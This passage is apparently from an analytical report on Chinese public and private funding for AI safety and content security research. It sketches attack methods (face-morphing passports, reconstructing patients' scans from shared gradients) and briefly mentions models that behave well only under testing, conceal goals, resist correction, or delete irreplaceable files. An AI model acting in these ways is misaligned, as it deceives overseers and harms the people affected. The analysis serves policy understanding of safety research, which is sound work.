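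A program can have high accuracy and still raise many false alarms, as with the false references in the major project on AI, and false alarms make up a larger share of its warnings as bad material gets rarer. The ministry required at least 80% accuracy in detecting false information but didn't state what share of the test posts would be false. If the share is 1%, a program that calls every post true is 99% accurate but catches no false posts. A program that judges 80% of false posts and 80% of true posts correctly also meets the target, but only about 4% of the posts it flagged would be false.

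The ministry did better in a 2023 topic on the dark web, the part of the internet that hides its users' identities. It required that at least 90% of detections be correct when such traffic makes up no more than 0.1% of the total. If π is the share of dark web traffic, d the share of it that the system catches and f the share of ordinary traffic it flags by mistake, the proportion of correct detections is

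πd / [πd + (1 − π)f].

If 0.1% of connections are ones a system should catch, and it catches them all, it can wrongly flag at most about one ordinary connection in 9,000 for 90% of its warnings to be right. The 2021 task on encrypted traffic allowed a false alarm rate of almost 10% in spotting nuisances. If that rate is the share of ordinary connections flagged, and nuisances also make up 0.1% of connections, fewer than one warning in a hundred would be right.

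Accuracy also measures only agreement with the labels. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for spreading untrue statements about a SARS-like illness, which turned out to be Covid-19. A classifier trained on police decisions would have been marked correct for flagging his message. Victims' losses eventually show whether a fraud label was right, but the authority that labels political rumours may have an interest in how they are labelled.

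### Fraud, minors and political control

Fraud and deepfakes are the easiest part of content security to justify, but the guides cover them poorly. The science ministry named online fraud in a 2023 topic on well-hidden nuisances, but the topic's targets are about finding spyware and other malicious code on phones and connected devices. A scammer who clones a relative's voice and makes an ordinary call leaves no such code. Another 2023 topic, on verifying callers' identities within 300 milliseconds, might do more against this kind of fraud, although the ministry didn't mention fraud there.

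The 2021 to 2023 guides, the 2024 list of directions and the major project's third batch do not mention deepfakes. In its 2024 call, however, NSFC asked for better detection of generated content.

Minors appear once, in the recommendation topic, as a group to monitor. The ministry set no target for reducing how much harmful material children see, so a team could meet every requirement by measuring their exposure precisely without reducing it.

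None of the guides mentions censorship, but research on several of their topics would be useful for it. In 2023 the ministry wanted systems that could detect social media users' views on political, economic and cultural events with more than 80% accuracy from few examples, and sort their intentions into at least 20 categories. Another 2023 topic covered the spread of public opinion across at least 50 media platforms in China and abroad. The team had to identify groups that are easily influenced, develop at least ten strategies for spreading information and reach at least 60% of the audience for a given theme. The ministry listed the control of false information as one use, but the same tools could also spread government messages, whether true or false.

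The ministry also listed hidden VPN traffic, along with ransomware and phishing, as malicious traffic to trace and block. Criminals use VPNs to hide, but many people in China use them to read foreign websites that the state blocks.

Tracing can extend from accounts to people. The consultation draft of the 2022 guide included a topic on matching virtual identities with real ones in society. In the final version, the ministry referred more vaguely to matching the "features" of virtual identities and physical entities, but raised the required scale to more than 100 million entities.

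### Is it AI safety research?

Whether this work counts as AI safety research depends first on what the term should cover. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", which makes it easy to include content security. Under Concordia AI's division between AI safety and AI security, much of the content research falls outside AI safety.

One argument for counting content security research as AI safety work is that models can cause harm through their answers. A filter that stops a chatbot from explaining how to make a poison prevents some of that harm. Developers outside China also use classifiers to block help with weapons or cyberattacks. Research on disguised requests, unreliable labels and rare events is useful for such filters, whoever funds it. Regulators who learn to test recommendation algorithms on ten platforms also gain staff and equipment that they could later use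 to test more dangerous systems.

Critics can reply that a filter changes nothing inside the model. Anyone who can download the model can run it without the filter, and a filter for forbidden text would not stop an AI agent from deleting a company's database. Content research also does not explain why a model might deceive its users or resist correction. Its goals can even conflict with safety, because more accurate censorship silences more people, and a system that finds easily influenced groups and steers what they read is a form of misuse that many safety researchers want to prevent.

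How far the methods carry over depends partly on technical differences between the tasks. Rumour detectors can be trained on huge numbers of labelled posts, and a missed rumour usually does limited damage. Instructions for a biological weapon are rare, and few people can label them. A single miss could be disastrous, so a filter that lets through one harmful answer in five would be unacceptable, though that rate may be tolerable for rumours. The general techniques are therefore more likely to carry over than the trained systems.

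Judging each topic by what the team studies is more useful than accepting or rejecting the whole category. Research on detecting false information uses AI as a tool, and people may have written all the posts, so it is AI safety research only in a very broad sense. The recommendation topic is a borderline case because it examines both how an AI system affects its users and how to exploit that effect.

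Two other topics are much more clearly research on safe and trustworthy AI. In 2021 the ministry planned two projects of 3 million yuan each on the weaknesses of AI models. Each team had to develop at least five robust algorithms, five ways to defend classifiers, three ways to reduce bias and five ways to evaluate security, and to apply them to networks with more than 100 million parameters. This work resembles the robustness research that NSFC funded under its plan on explainable AI.

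In 2022 the ministry went further, with a task on evaluating AI algorithms and monitoring their risks while they run. The team had to detect at least 100 attack methods with at least 90% accuracy and build a sandbox, a closed test environment, on a Chinese supercomputer. It also had to monitor more than 80% of the algorithms in key fields, with equipment in at least three provinces. The ministry tied the task to the state's regulation of online algorithms, so the same platform could check a model for hidden backdoors or a news feed for forbidden content. The task's targets cover known attacks but not models that behave well only during tests.

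## Provincial money in Shanghai, Beijing and Guangdong

Provinces and large cities also fund AI research, in different ways. Shanghai's science commission runs a funding call with a laboratory that does the same kind of research as the applicants. Beijing has permanent institutes that work on AI safety, but their budgets are hard to find. Guangdong gives small grants to thousands of researchers in every field of science and publishes the title of each project.

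### The Shanghai call of 2025

On 30 April 2025, the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Science and Technology and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute that builds and tests large models, jointly issued a call for basic research on large models for general AI (*关于发布2025年上海市“通用人工智能大模型”基础研究专项指南（第一批）的通知*). One stated aim is to make better use of the laboratory as a platform for innovation.

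The call offers up to two grants of 500,000 yuan (about 70,000 US dollars) in each of nine technical directions. Projects run from July 2025 to June 2026. One team per direction can then win another million yuan if evaluators rate its work excellent. The commission and the laboratory also offer up to three grants of 250,000 yuan for studies of how well the programme works, with a second grant of the same size for the best. If they award every possible grant, the call will cost 9.75 million yuan in its first phase and 9.25 million in its second. The total of 19 million is a little over half of what NSFC planned to spend on its 2024 call on data science and AI.

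| Direction | What teams should develop | Stated link to safety |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Learning by robots | Robots that explore their surroundings and teach themselves new skills | None |
| 2. Self-evolving models | Models that keep learning in changing environments and improve by working with other models | None |
| 3. Reasoning in science | Rewards and algorithms that help models reflect and go back over their steps | None |
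| 4. Long-term planning | Agents that carry out long, complex tasks with more autonomy | Robustness, as an aid to performance |
| 5. Traceable models | Models whose answers people can trace to a source | Explainability |
| 6. Training data | Ways to measure and improve poor-quality data | None |
| 7. Handling of objects | Robot control that combines force, position, sight and touch | Robustness, as an aid to performance |
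| 8. Video | Efficient models that understand long videos | None |
| 9. Generated content | Methods to detect AI-generated content and trace it to a model | Security risks of generated content |

Only direction 9 starts from a risk. It requires teams to improve detectors so that they work on unfamiliar material and resist attempts to fool them. Teams must also trace content to the model that produced it, which is harder than detection.

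One way to trace images uses the faint patterns that a generator leaves in everything it makes. Suppose a team has n images from generator k. It runs each image x through a program D that removes noise, and subtracts the result from the original. What remains is mostly fine grain. Averaging over many images cancels out what the pictures depict and leaves the generator's pattern:

F_k = (1/n) Σ [xᵢ − D(xᵢ)].

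For a new image, the team measures how closely its grain matches each known pattern and picks the best match. The best match will always be a known generator, even if an unknown one made the image, so the team needs a minimum match below which it calls the source unknown. If the minimum is too low, the team will attribute images to the wrong company's model, and if it is too high, the team will call most sources unknown. Compression makes both errors more likely because it removes fine grain. The commission and the laboratory published no targets for either error.

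Direction 5 is also useful for safety. Its teams have to change the design of language models, for instance by adding an external memory, so that users can find out where an answer came from. In one such design, the model looks up documents z before it answers question x, and the chance of answer y is

P(y | x) = Σ P(z | x) × P(y | x, z).

Suppose the model gives document A a weight of 0.7 and document B a weight of 0.3. It would give the answer with a probability of 10% if it relied on A and 90% if it relied on B. Multiplying each weight by its probability gives 0.07 and 0.27, so B accounts for about 79% of the answer, even though A has more weight. A doctor could then read document B before acting on the advice. The calculation doesn't show whether B is correct, and it misses anything the model learned in training.

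Three other directions aim for more autonomy but include no work on supervising it. Agents that plan over long tasks must be very reliable at each step. An agent that makes the right choice 99% of the time, with independent errors, completes a 100-step task without a mistake only 37% of the time, which is probably why teams must make agents more robust. But a wrong step can also do harm, such as deleting a file that nobody can restore, and no direction covers which actions an agent should leave to people. Direction 2, like NSFC's 2026 guide on explainable AI, asks for models that improve themselves but includes no work on supervising them.

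The call has no research direction on value alignment, misuse, or testing models for dangerous abilities. It is the "first batch" for 2025, so later batches may have covered these topics.

### How a laboratory can receive public money and help to hand it out

State-backed laboratories normally receive public money to do research. In the Shanghai call, the laboratory also does much of a funding agency's work:

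1. The commission publishes the call, which gives it official standing, and both bodies put their names to the topics.
2. Applicants take five paper copies of their proposal to the laboratory's office, which doesn't accept them by post or courier.
3. Reviewers choose the winners. The commission left the method of review to a later announcement.
4. The laboratory negotiates with each winning team over the form of the results, the assessment targets and the tests. A team that can't reach agreement loses the grant.
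5. Each team draws up its budget under the laboratory's own rules for basic research funds.

The last step suggests that the money passes through the laboratory, but the notice doesn't show whose budget it comes from. The laboratory acts much like a lead body in the key R&D programme, except that its own researchers work on the same subjects as the teams it funds.

This has practical advantages, because people who train large models know where the models fail and can choose tests that are only a few weeks old. Negotiating targets after selection also suits exploratory work, since a team can explain which results it could realistically deliver. In the key R&D programme, by contrast, a bidder must accept every target in the published guide.

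It also creates conflicts of interest. The laboratory's staff may prefer topics that help their own models, and the notice doesn't bar the laboratory itself from applying. Applicants can ask to exclude particular reviewers if their institution sends an official letter with names and reasons, but they can't avoid negotiating with the laboratory. Suppose a team under direction 9 finds that its detector works on every generator except one from the laboratory. The team would have to report this awkward result to the laboratory, with which it had agreed the terms for winning another million yuan.

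Private negotiation also makes the programme harder to study. Outsiders can read only the general aims of the Shanghai projects, whereas they can check the targets in the 2026 guide of the national major project on AI and find the gaps in them.

### The laboratory's own safety research

The Shanghai AI Laboratory has done more on safety than its call suggests. Flames, its test of harmlessness and Chinese values, consists of requests that people wrote to draw out bad answers.

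SALAD-Bench, a test that the laboratory's researchers published in 2024, covers a wider range of requests. It sorts harmful requests into broad areas, then into narrower tasks and categories, so that developers can see where a model is weak. It also includes multiple-choice questions and requests rewritten with known attack methods. A separate model judges the written answers.

Scoring plain and disguised requests separately matters because an average can hide a weakness. Suppose 80% of a test's requests are plain and a model handles 95% of those safely, but only 60% of the disguised ones. Its overall score is a respectable 88%, even though it fails on four in ten disguised requests. Multiple-choice questions are easy to mark without a judge, but they test whether a model can recognise a safe answer. A model that can do so may still give a harmful answer when a user asks for one.

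The laboratory's other main contribution is a framework for managing the risks of the most advanced models, published with Concordia AI in July 2025. The framework sets two thresholds for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. A developer whose model passes the "yellow line" should add safeguards before releasing it, and one whose model passes the "red line" should stop. The framework is voluntary. It also depends on tests that bring out everything a model can do, because careless testing can place a model below a line it has crossed.

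The laboratory thus helped write a framework on catastrophic risks within three months of a funding call that left those risks out. It may prefer to keep such work in-house, where it can control dangerous test material. Its partners at the commission may also care more about improving models than about these risks.

Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, count the laboratory among several Chinese institutions that have done substantial work on safety evaluation. These institutions test for ordinary risks that concern the government, such as answers that it thinks damage China's image, and for catastrophic ones, such as advice on making dangerous chemicals. Singer and colleagues add that the quality and nature of the tests are sometimes unclear.

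### Beijing's institutes

Beijing also awards grants through open competition, including the Haidian joint fund's grant for content security on users' devices, but the city's permanent institutions matter more for broader work on AI safety.

The best known is the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a government-backed research centre that develops large models and has tested models for safety. A newer one is the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which opened in 2024 under Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Zeng also directs a Beijing key laboratory on safe AI and "superalignment", which means keeping AI systems in line with human values even when they become more capable than the people who supervise them. Neither the research directions in the Shanghai call nor the NSFC guides discussed above name that problem.

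A limited search found no published account of who funds the Beijing institute or how much it receives. "Beijing key laboratory" (北京市重点实验室) is a status that the city's science authorities grant to research groups inside existing institutions. It indicates official support, but not the amount or main source of a group's money. A researcher in such a laboratory may be funded mostly by NSFC grants, a salary from the host institution or direct support from the city.

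This makes Beijing the hardest of the three to judge. A permanent institute can employ people for years, which suits slow research with no obvious product, but it can also change its programme without announcing the change. A grant call is a public record of what officials wanted on a particular date, while an institute leaves no such record unless it publishes its plans.

### The China AI Safety and Development Association

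The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), also based in Beijing, is easy to confuse with the city's safety institute. It describes itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes in Britain, the United States and other countries. It was launched in February 2025 on the sidelines of an international AI summit in Paris. Its Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, means "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", so the English name reverses the order of the two goals.

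According to Singer and colleagues, CnAISDA is a coalition of existing institutions and is very different from the original British and American institutes, which are government organizations that test advanced models. Its members include Tsinghua University, BAAI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and two research bodies linked to the industry ministry. Canada, France and India have also built their institutes from existing organizations. Singer and colleagues think a network suited the Chinese government because it avoided having to choose one of several competing institutions.

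CnAISDA mainly represents China in international discussions and advises the government. As of June 2025, researchers had found few signs that it would test models or take on other domestic tasks. Its members test models under their own names, presumably with their own money.

CnAISDA's exact relationship to the government is unclear, though its leaders have credibly claimed official support. Tsinghua is at the centre of the network, and CnAISDA's listed address and telephone number are at the university. The network's prominent figures include Fu Ying, a former deputy foreign minister; Andrew Yao, a computer scientist; and Xue Lan, who advises the State Council.

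One member, the China Center for Information Industry Development, has little connection to AI safety. It belongs to the industry ministry and coordinates more than 20 organizations, including the semiconductor industry's association. Singer and colleagues suggest that it might provide administrative services to the network or represent industrial interests alongside the safety specialists.

CnAISDA therefore isn't a funder, and nothing in the authors' account suggests that it awards grants. It could still affect funding indirectly, because NSFC must consult universities and research institutes when it writes its yearly guide, and CnAISDA's members are among the institutions with the most to contribute on AI. The authors expect the network's real influence to come through its members, who gained standing from its launch. An adviser who has spoken for China abroad on catastrophic risks may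 find it easier to get a research topic on those risks into a funding guide at home.

This may not happen quickly. The authors think the government backed CnAISDA mainly to take part in international discussions, and that economic growth remains its priority. By mid-2025 they had found no case in which the network's work abroad had led to safety policies at home. But they think several of the network's experts sincerely worry about catastrophic risks, and they trace those worries to a small group of Chinese scientists in the late 2010s, well before the government had a diplomatic use for such concerns.

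### Guangdong's 3,101 small grants

Guangdong publishes the most detailed record of the three. The provincial science department's spreadsheet *2025年度广东省基础与应用基础研究基金自然科学基金面上和杰出青年拟立项项目及资金安排表* lists 3,101 grants proposed for 2025, with the title, institution, project leader and amount of each. They total 400.1 million yuan (about 56 million dollars), all due for payment that year.

The grants come in two sizes. General projects (面上) receive 100,000 yuan and projects for distinguished young scientists (杰出青年) receive one million. The totals show how many there are of each. If a is the number of general projects and b the number for distinguished young scientists, then

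a + b = 3,101 and 0.1a + b = 400.1,

which gives b = 100 and a = 3,001. A quarter of the money therefore goes to 100 people.

Most of the titles are about medicine, agriculture, materials and engineering. They are so varied that researchers must largely have chosen their own topics, as they do in NSFC's yearly round. The list is therefore better evidence of what Guangdong scientists wanted to study and what reviewers accepted than of what officials asked for.

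A search for AI safety needs a rule, because the usual words appear everywhere. In the count below, a title qualifies if it names one of four things:

- an attack on an AI model, or the security or robustness of one
- the detection, tracing or control of faked or AI-generated content
- the protection of a model against theft
- the risks of AI in general

Explainable models for a single medical or engineering problem don't qualify, and neither do general cybersecurity and the hiding of messages in images.

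The first 121 of the list's 186 pages contain about 1,970 grants worth about 254 million yuan. They cover the universities, hospitals and institutes under provincial departments, and the beginning of the section on Guangzhou. Thirteen of the grants qualify by title. All are for general projects, so together they are worth 1.3 million yuan, about 0.5% of the money on those pages.

| Subject | Titles | Total | Example |
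|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on AI models, their security and robustness | 7 | 700,000 yuan | Methods of attacking and defending AI models (AI模型攻击及防御方法研究), Sun Yat-sen University |
| Faked or AI-generated content | 4 | 400,000 yuan | Digital watermarks for controlling and tracing AI-generated images, Jinan University |
| Ownership of models | 1 | 100,000 yuan | Watermarks for models that several parties train together, South China University of Technology |
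| Risks of AI in general | 1 | 100,000 yuan | Identifying and governing the potential risks of AI, South China University of Technology |

If qualifying titles were as common on the remaining pages, the whole list would contain about 20, worth two million yuan. The true figure could be higher or lower, because those pages cover institutions under city governments, and cities differ greatly in how many computer scientists they have.

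The count also depends on the rule, because seven other titles are debatable. They include projects on formal verification for self-driving tests, on whether the data that language models use for recommendations is trustworthy, and on the ethical risks of people working with machines. Adding all seven would bring the total for the same 121 pages to 20 projects and two million yuan, which is still less than 1% of the money.

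A keyword search alone would have given a very different result. The word for "robust" (鲁棒) appears in at least 15 titles on these pages, but most of them are unrelated to AI safety. One is about steering a rocket, another about estimating signals from a radar, and a third about predicting soil moisture. "Alignment" (对齐) appears in a project on cancer data, where it means matching the statistical patterns of different datasets. "Controllable" (可控) usually describes how chemists build materials. In the one title about controllable video generation, it most likely means a user can steer what the video shows.

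### What the Guangdong projects study

Two of the 13 projects show how specific such work can be. A team at Guangzhou University studies face-morphing attacks on identity checks. The attacker blends photographs of two people, A and B, into one picture,

m = ½A + ½B,

and puts it in a passport. A face-recognition program compares the passport photograph with a live picture of the traveller and accepts the match if their similarity exceeds a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, two photographs of the same person usually score 0.8, and photographs of strangers score 0.2. The blended picture might score 0.6 against both A and B, so both could travel on the same passport. One defence is to subtract the traveller's live picture from the blend. If A is standing at the gate, 2m − A gives B, a second face that shouldn't be there. With an honest passport, the result is simply A again. In practice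 the photographs differ in lighting and angle, so the subtraction leaves a blurred face and the program needs a further test to tell the two cases apart.

A project at the South China University of Technology is about attacks that reconstruct private data from a model. One common version targets hospitals that train a model together. Each hospital keeps its scans and shares only the gradient g, the list of adjustments that its scans imply for the model's parameters. An attacker who intercepts g can start with random noise and change it step by step to find

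x* = the image x that minimises ‖∇L(x) − g‖²,

where ∇L(x) is the gradient that image x would have produced. When the two gradients nearly match, x* often resembles the patient's original scan. Hospitals can add noise to g before they share it, but more noise makes the model less accurate. The university's team also plans to assess how secure models are, which could help hospitals choose how much noise to add.

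The other projects on attacks cover self-driving cars, vision models in unfamiliar conditions and robots' 3D vision systems. A researcher at Sun Yat-sen University is studying how to govern AI-generated false health information. This is the only one of the four projects on content whose title focuses on governance.

None of the 13 titles mentions large models, value alignment, deception by models or human control over advanced systems. At least 18 other titles on the same pages mention large models, and many of those projects use the models for a practical purpose, such as screening for cancer, finding flaws in software or classifying historic buildings. The size of the grants may be one reason the 13 don't mention large models. With 100,000 yuan (about 14,000 dollars), a researcher can attack and repair a small image classifier on a single computer, but can't run many experiments on the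 largest language models.

Larger grants didn't go to safety either. The distinguished young scientists on these pages include one who works on cybersecurity, studying how to share intelligence about network threats, and one who uses large models for strategic games among groups. Another received one million yuan to study how companies can use generative AI for content marketing, almost as much as the 13 safety projects combined.

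### What local money adds

Local grants reach researchers whom the big national projects tend to miss. In Guangdong, for example, a single researcher at Guangzhou Maritime University received a grant to detect deepfakes by comparing different kinds of media. According to its title, the project aims for a version light enough to run on ordinary equipment. The province also funds scientists outside the mainland system. Universities in Hong Kong and Macau received 6.6 million yuan on this list. That includes one of the 13 safety grants, which funds work on self-driving models that account for their own uncertainty.

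Shanghai's commission also lets researchers use its money to extend projects that NSFC or the science ministry has already funded, if they explain how the new project differs. A team with an NSFC grant on generated content could use the Shanghai money to add a method for tracing that content. The commission doesn't limit how many national grants a project leader may hold, so a researcher with several wouldn't have to give one up.

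Shanghai and Guangdong mostly add money to subjects that central funders already support. Both fund work on detecting AI-generated content, and Guangdong's researchers also study attacks, watermarks and robustness, all of which appeared in NSFC's 2024 call. Subjects scarce in national guides, such as models that resist correction, are missing from the Shanghai directions and the 13 Guangdong titles. Beijing's institute and key laboratory are the most likely exceptions, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework covers some of the same dangers.

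The best-documented sums are also the smallest. Direction 9 of the Shanghai call offers at most two million yuan over both phases, and the 13 Guangdong grants total 1.3 million. Outsiders cannot easily find out how much the Shanghai AI Laboratory spends on testing models or how much Beijing pays for its safety institute. A team of ten researchers at either institution could cost more each year than all 13 Guangdong grants, so the published grants may be only a small part of what these governments spend on AI safety.

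## How much of the money goes to safety

No Chinese funder publishes a total for AI safety. Outsiders have to estimate one from guides and grant lists, and their estimates can differ more than thirtyfold depending on what they count.

### The foundation's budget and the calls that name safety

NSFC publishes the most complete figures. It budgeted 41.86 billion yuan (about 6.15 billion US dollars) for grants in 2026, 6.09% more than it spent in 2025, according to CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster. The grants cover 18 kinds of programme and make up 81.71% of the foundation's general public budget. Yicai Global's *China's Basic Research Funder to Back Nearly 70,000 Projects* (2026) reports that NSFC announced more than 69,560 new projects in August 2026, about 31% more than the year before.

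That works out at about 600,000 yuan per new project. This is only a rough guide to grant size, because the year's money also pays for projects that began earlier, and the new ones will draw on later budgets.

Nearly three-quarters of the increase came from the Young Scientists Fund (Category C), which often gives researchers their first grant. NSFC added 12,046 of these grants, increasing their number by half. Researchers propose their own topics for them, so the expansion could bring in more work on safety even if no funder requests it in a guide.

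The calls that explicitly mention safety are very small by comparison. The table covers the plan on explainable AI and the two special calls that mention alignment. It assumes that NSFC splits each call's money evenly among the listed directions. For the plan on explainable AI, a direction counts as safety if it aims to make AI models in general more robust, secure or explainable.

| NSFC call | Planned total (yuan) | Safety directions | Estimated safety money (yuan) |
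|---|---|---|---|
| Explainable AI, 2022 | 34–44m | 3 of 12 | 8.5–11m |
| Explainable AI, 2023 | 38–48m | 2 of 18 | 4.2–5.3m |
| Explainable AI, 2024 | about 38m | 2 of 19 | 4m |
| Explainable AI, 2025 | 48–60m | 1 of 17 | 2.8–3.5m |
| Explainable AI, 2026 | 22–30m | 0 of 11 | 0 |
| Generative AI, December 2023 | 3m | 1 or 2 of 6 | 0.5–1m |
| Data science and AI, November 2024 | 35m | 3 of 12 | 8.75m |

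The last column adds up to between 29 and 34 million yuan over five years, or about 6 million a year. Set against the 2026 budget, that gives

6 million / 41.86 billion = 0.014%,

or one yuan in about 7,000. The years don't match, since the calls date from 2022 to 2026 and the budget is for 2026 alone. This makes little difference. With the 2025 spending of about 39.5 billion yuan, the share is 0.015%.

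The estimate for the plan on explainable AI is probably too high, because most of its safety directions offered only small grants. But the total leaves out the yearly round, where any computer scientist can propose a robustness project. The 0.014% is a share of a budget that also pays for medicine, chemistry and geology. To show how NSFC divides its AI money, the total would have to be compared with NSFC's spending on AI.

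### What the AI grants of 2018 to 2024 add

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Data and Research Hotspot Analyses*, studied seven years of applications to NSFC and its grants in AI. They compared the numbers from year to year and used data mining to find the most popular research topics and how these changed.

They found that applications in 2024 were 2.06 times the 2018 level, grants 1.46 times and total funding 1.55 times. Over six years this means growth of about 13% a year in applications, 6.5% in grants and 7.6% in money. The chance of winning therefore fell to about 1.46 / 2.06 = 71% of what it had been. If 20 of every 100 applicants had won in 2018, about 14 of every 100 would have won in 2024. The average grant grew by only 6%. (The English abstract says "times higher", which could mean even faster growth, but the chance of winning falls on either reading.)

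Competition on this scale probably affects safety research. An applicant with a one-in-seven chance has good reason to choose a topic that most reviewers already value, such as robustness, which they value because researchers can measure it. Most reviewers do not yet value the study of models that hide their intentions, and few Chinese reviewers have worked on it.

Xie and colleagues also found that research teams are getting younger, and they conclude that funded research reflects the field's popular topics and helps lead the field. But searching for popular topics is a poor way to find small ones. A safety subject could triple from five grants to fifteen and still not show up among thousands of projects on computer vision and language.

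### An estimate from grant titles

Guangdong's published list of grants gives a rougher estimate, but a wider one because it covers projects that researchers proposed themselves. Of the roughly 1,970 grants counted earlier, the 13 with safety titles received 0.51% of the money, or 0.79% if the seven debatable ones are included.

If safety had the same share of NSFC's budget, it would get

0.51% × 41.86 billion ≈ 214 million yuan a year,

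or 330 million with the debatable titles. By number of grants, the same method suggests 460 to 700 of the 69,560 new projects.

These figures depend on a bold assumption. Guangdong's scientists may work on different subjects from NSFC-funded scientists nationwide, and all 13 safety grants were of the smallest size. NSFC also spends part of its budget on research centres and expensive instruments, which may have little to do with AI safety. Still, the method gives a total 35 to 55 times as large as the 6 million yuan a year from named calls, which shows how much a count of those calls can miss.

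Calculating safety's share of AI money also requires knowing how much of NSFC's budget goes to AI. If safety receives 0.51% of the whole budget and AI receives 5%, safety gets about 10% of the AI money. If AI receives 10%, safety gets about 5%. Without a reliable figure for AI's share of the budget, an estimate of the safety share could easily be wrong by a factor of two, even if the Guangdong rate applied exactly.

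### Why there is no official figure

NSFC sorts grants by discipline. For example, when its information sciences department invited ideas in September 2026 for what it calls major non-consensus projects, it asked applicants to pick one of the department's second-level application codes. NSFC could add up the money under each code, but the total for machine learning would combine any safety projects with hundreds that have nothing to do with safety.

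Even when a guide names safety, it is usually one direction among many, and a grant under that direction may pay for work other than safety. For example, under "intrinsic safety and controllability" in the 2024 call, a team could work on copyright protection alone.

Application guides are also getting harder to access. On 30 September 2026 NSFC announced eight, including one for a joint AI fund with the city of Shenzhen and another on combining AI with energy science. The notices, collected in ScienceNet's *自然科学基金委发布8个项目申请指南* (2026), tell universities and applicants to log in to the grants system to see the guides. NSFC could issue a new call that includes safety research this way without outsiders noticing.

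The first 2026 guide for the national major project on AI omits the budget, so outsiders can only guess the cost of its three projects on scientific hallucinations. If each received 9.6 million yuan, roughly the average in 2022, together they would cost 29 million, about as much as all of NSFC's named safety directions in five years. The matching funds that the project office requires would add at least 115 million. Whether that counts as state funding depends on who provides it, which could be a private company or a city government.

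A published budget would also differ from what the office ends up spending. In its notice for the first round of 2027, the office says it will assess projects at key stages and then decide how to continue supporting them. Project partners divide the money by private agreement, so outsiders can't see how much goes to a university's safety group and how much to a company that builds the software.

Safety spending is hardest to see in laboratories, because the same engineers and computers may both build and test models. If a laboratory spends 100 million yuan training a model and 2 million testing it for dangerous abilities, the safety share is about 2%. The share could be several times higher if the laboratory also counts work that makes the model follow instructions reliably.

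### Independent money and the state

In October 2026 the newsletter ChinaTalk argued that independent AI safety work in China "has basically no money" and that this leaves the state to lead. On this view, the main obstacle is a lack of money. Its writer met many talented people in Beijing who wanted to work on AI safety full time but had no career open to them beyond a few positions and poorly funded doctorates.

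China has 539 billionaires, so one or two generous donors could pay for a whole field. But the Charity Law of 2016 puts charitable work under the leadership of the Communist Party, and donors tend to choose causes that officials already approve of. Health received 37% of donations in 2023 and education 25%. A separate 2016 law requires foreign donors to register an office or work through an approved Chinese partner, supervised by the public security authorities. Many Chinese non-profits that once got 80–90% of their money from abroad now get that share from within China.

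Total charitable giving is also much smaller in China, where charities received about 21 billion dollars in 2023, compared with 557 billion in the United States. A writer in ChinaTalk estimates that Western philanthropists give 250 to 600 million dollars a year to AI safety, and expects the total to pass a billion by next year, once Anthropic and OpenAI have sold shares to the public.

About 10% of Chinese donations went to scientific research. That is around 2.1 billion dollars, equal to a third of NSFC's 2026 grant budget. Donors could fund safety research as science, without a new category of charity. They seldom do, perhaps out of caution or lack of interest, and the law explains only the caution.

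The funding guides support ChinaTalk's claim that the state leads, though only in a limited sense. NSFC asked for research on value alignment in 2023, and officials have since put safety topics into several programmes. But the state spends much less on this work than on developing AI. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) describes a state-led fund of 8.2 billion dollars (about 56 billion yuan) for AI start-ups. That is more than NSFC's annual grant budget, although the fund will presumably invest it over several years.

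State calls also do little for independent organisations. Only a registered host institution can receive an NSFC grant. For the 2027 round of the major project on AI, a team's member institutions must have existed as legal entities before 30 January 2026 and have strong research capacity. They also need a recommendation from a body on the office's list, such as a ministry, a provincial science department or an industry association. A small new non-profit with an unusual idea would struggle to meet any of these requirements, so adding safety topics to the guides would mostly help professors.

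ChinaTalk's larger worry is that a state-run system favours people with credentials and topics with official support, whereas independent groups in the West can spend years on questions that neither governments nor leading companies think important. The existing institutions partly fit this description. According to ChinaTalk, none of the big state-backed ones focuses mainly on safety. The Shanghai AI Laboratory comes closest, with a dedicated safety programme, and it produced roughly one in ten of the papers in Concordia AI's database of Chinese research on frontier AI safety.

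NSFC's non-consensus projects could support unpopular safety research. The information sciences department wants ideas that are important, risky and so disputed that ordinary review would probably reject them. A study of whether models conceal their goals would fit this description well. The department offers 1 to 10 million yuan per project for up to five years, with more money at later stages for promising work, and the grants don't count towards a researcher's limit on projects. However, it hasn't reserved any of this money for safety, and applicants need a job at a research institution, so the scheme can't help a young person start a career.

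Companies are a third source of money. In October 2026 ByteDance's AI research unit, Seed, set up an "Alignment and Preparedness" team and began recruiting ten researchers, according to The News International's *China’s ByteDance makes major AI safety push with global hiring drive*. Seed promised the team computing power comparable to that of its model developers. The Paper, a Chinese newspaper, called the team the first such division at a leading Chinese AI developer. If Seed keeps its promise, the ten researchers could run experiments on large models that a 500,000-yuan NSFC grant would not pay for. The researchers would be no more independent than the staff of a state laboratory, since their employer sells the models they study.

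### Comparisons with the United States and Britain

The best foreign comparison is the US National Science Foundation (NSF), NSFC's counterpart. The Federation of American Scientists' *Trust Issues* estimated that 10–15% of the AI money from NSF's computer science directorate went to trustworthy AI between 2018 and 2022.

The researchers searched NSF's public database of grants for words such as "machine learning", which returned about 1,000 grants a year, and drew 100 at random from each year. They read each title and abstract, removed the grants that weren't about AI and sorted the rest by main purpose. Robustness and safety received about 6% of the AI money, while explainability and fairness got about 2% each. Privacy's share grew from under 1% to over 6%. Counting grants with a secondary interest in these subjects raised the overall share to about 18%.

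The analysts warn that the figures are approximate, and the small samples are one reason. Suppose 60 of a year's 100 grants were about AI and 12% of those were about trustworthy AI. The margin of error would be

1.96 × √(0.12 × 0.88 / 60) ≈ 8 percentage points,

so the true share could be anywhere from 4% to 20%. Over all five years the margin would be less than 4 points, which makes the average more reliable than any single year.

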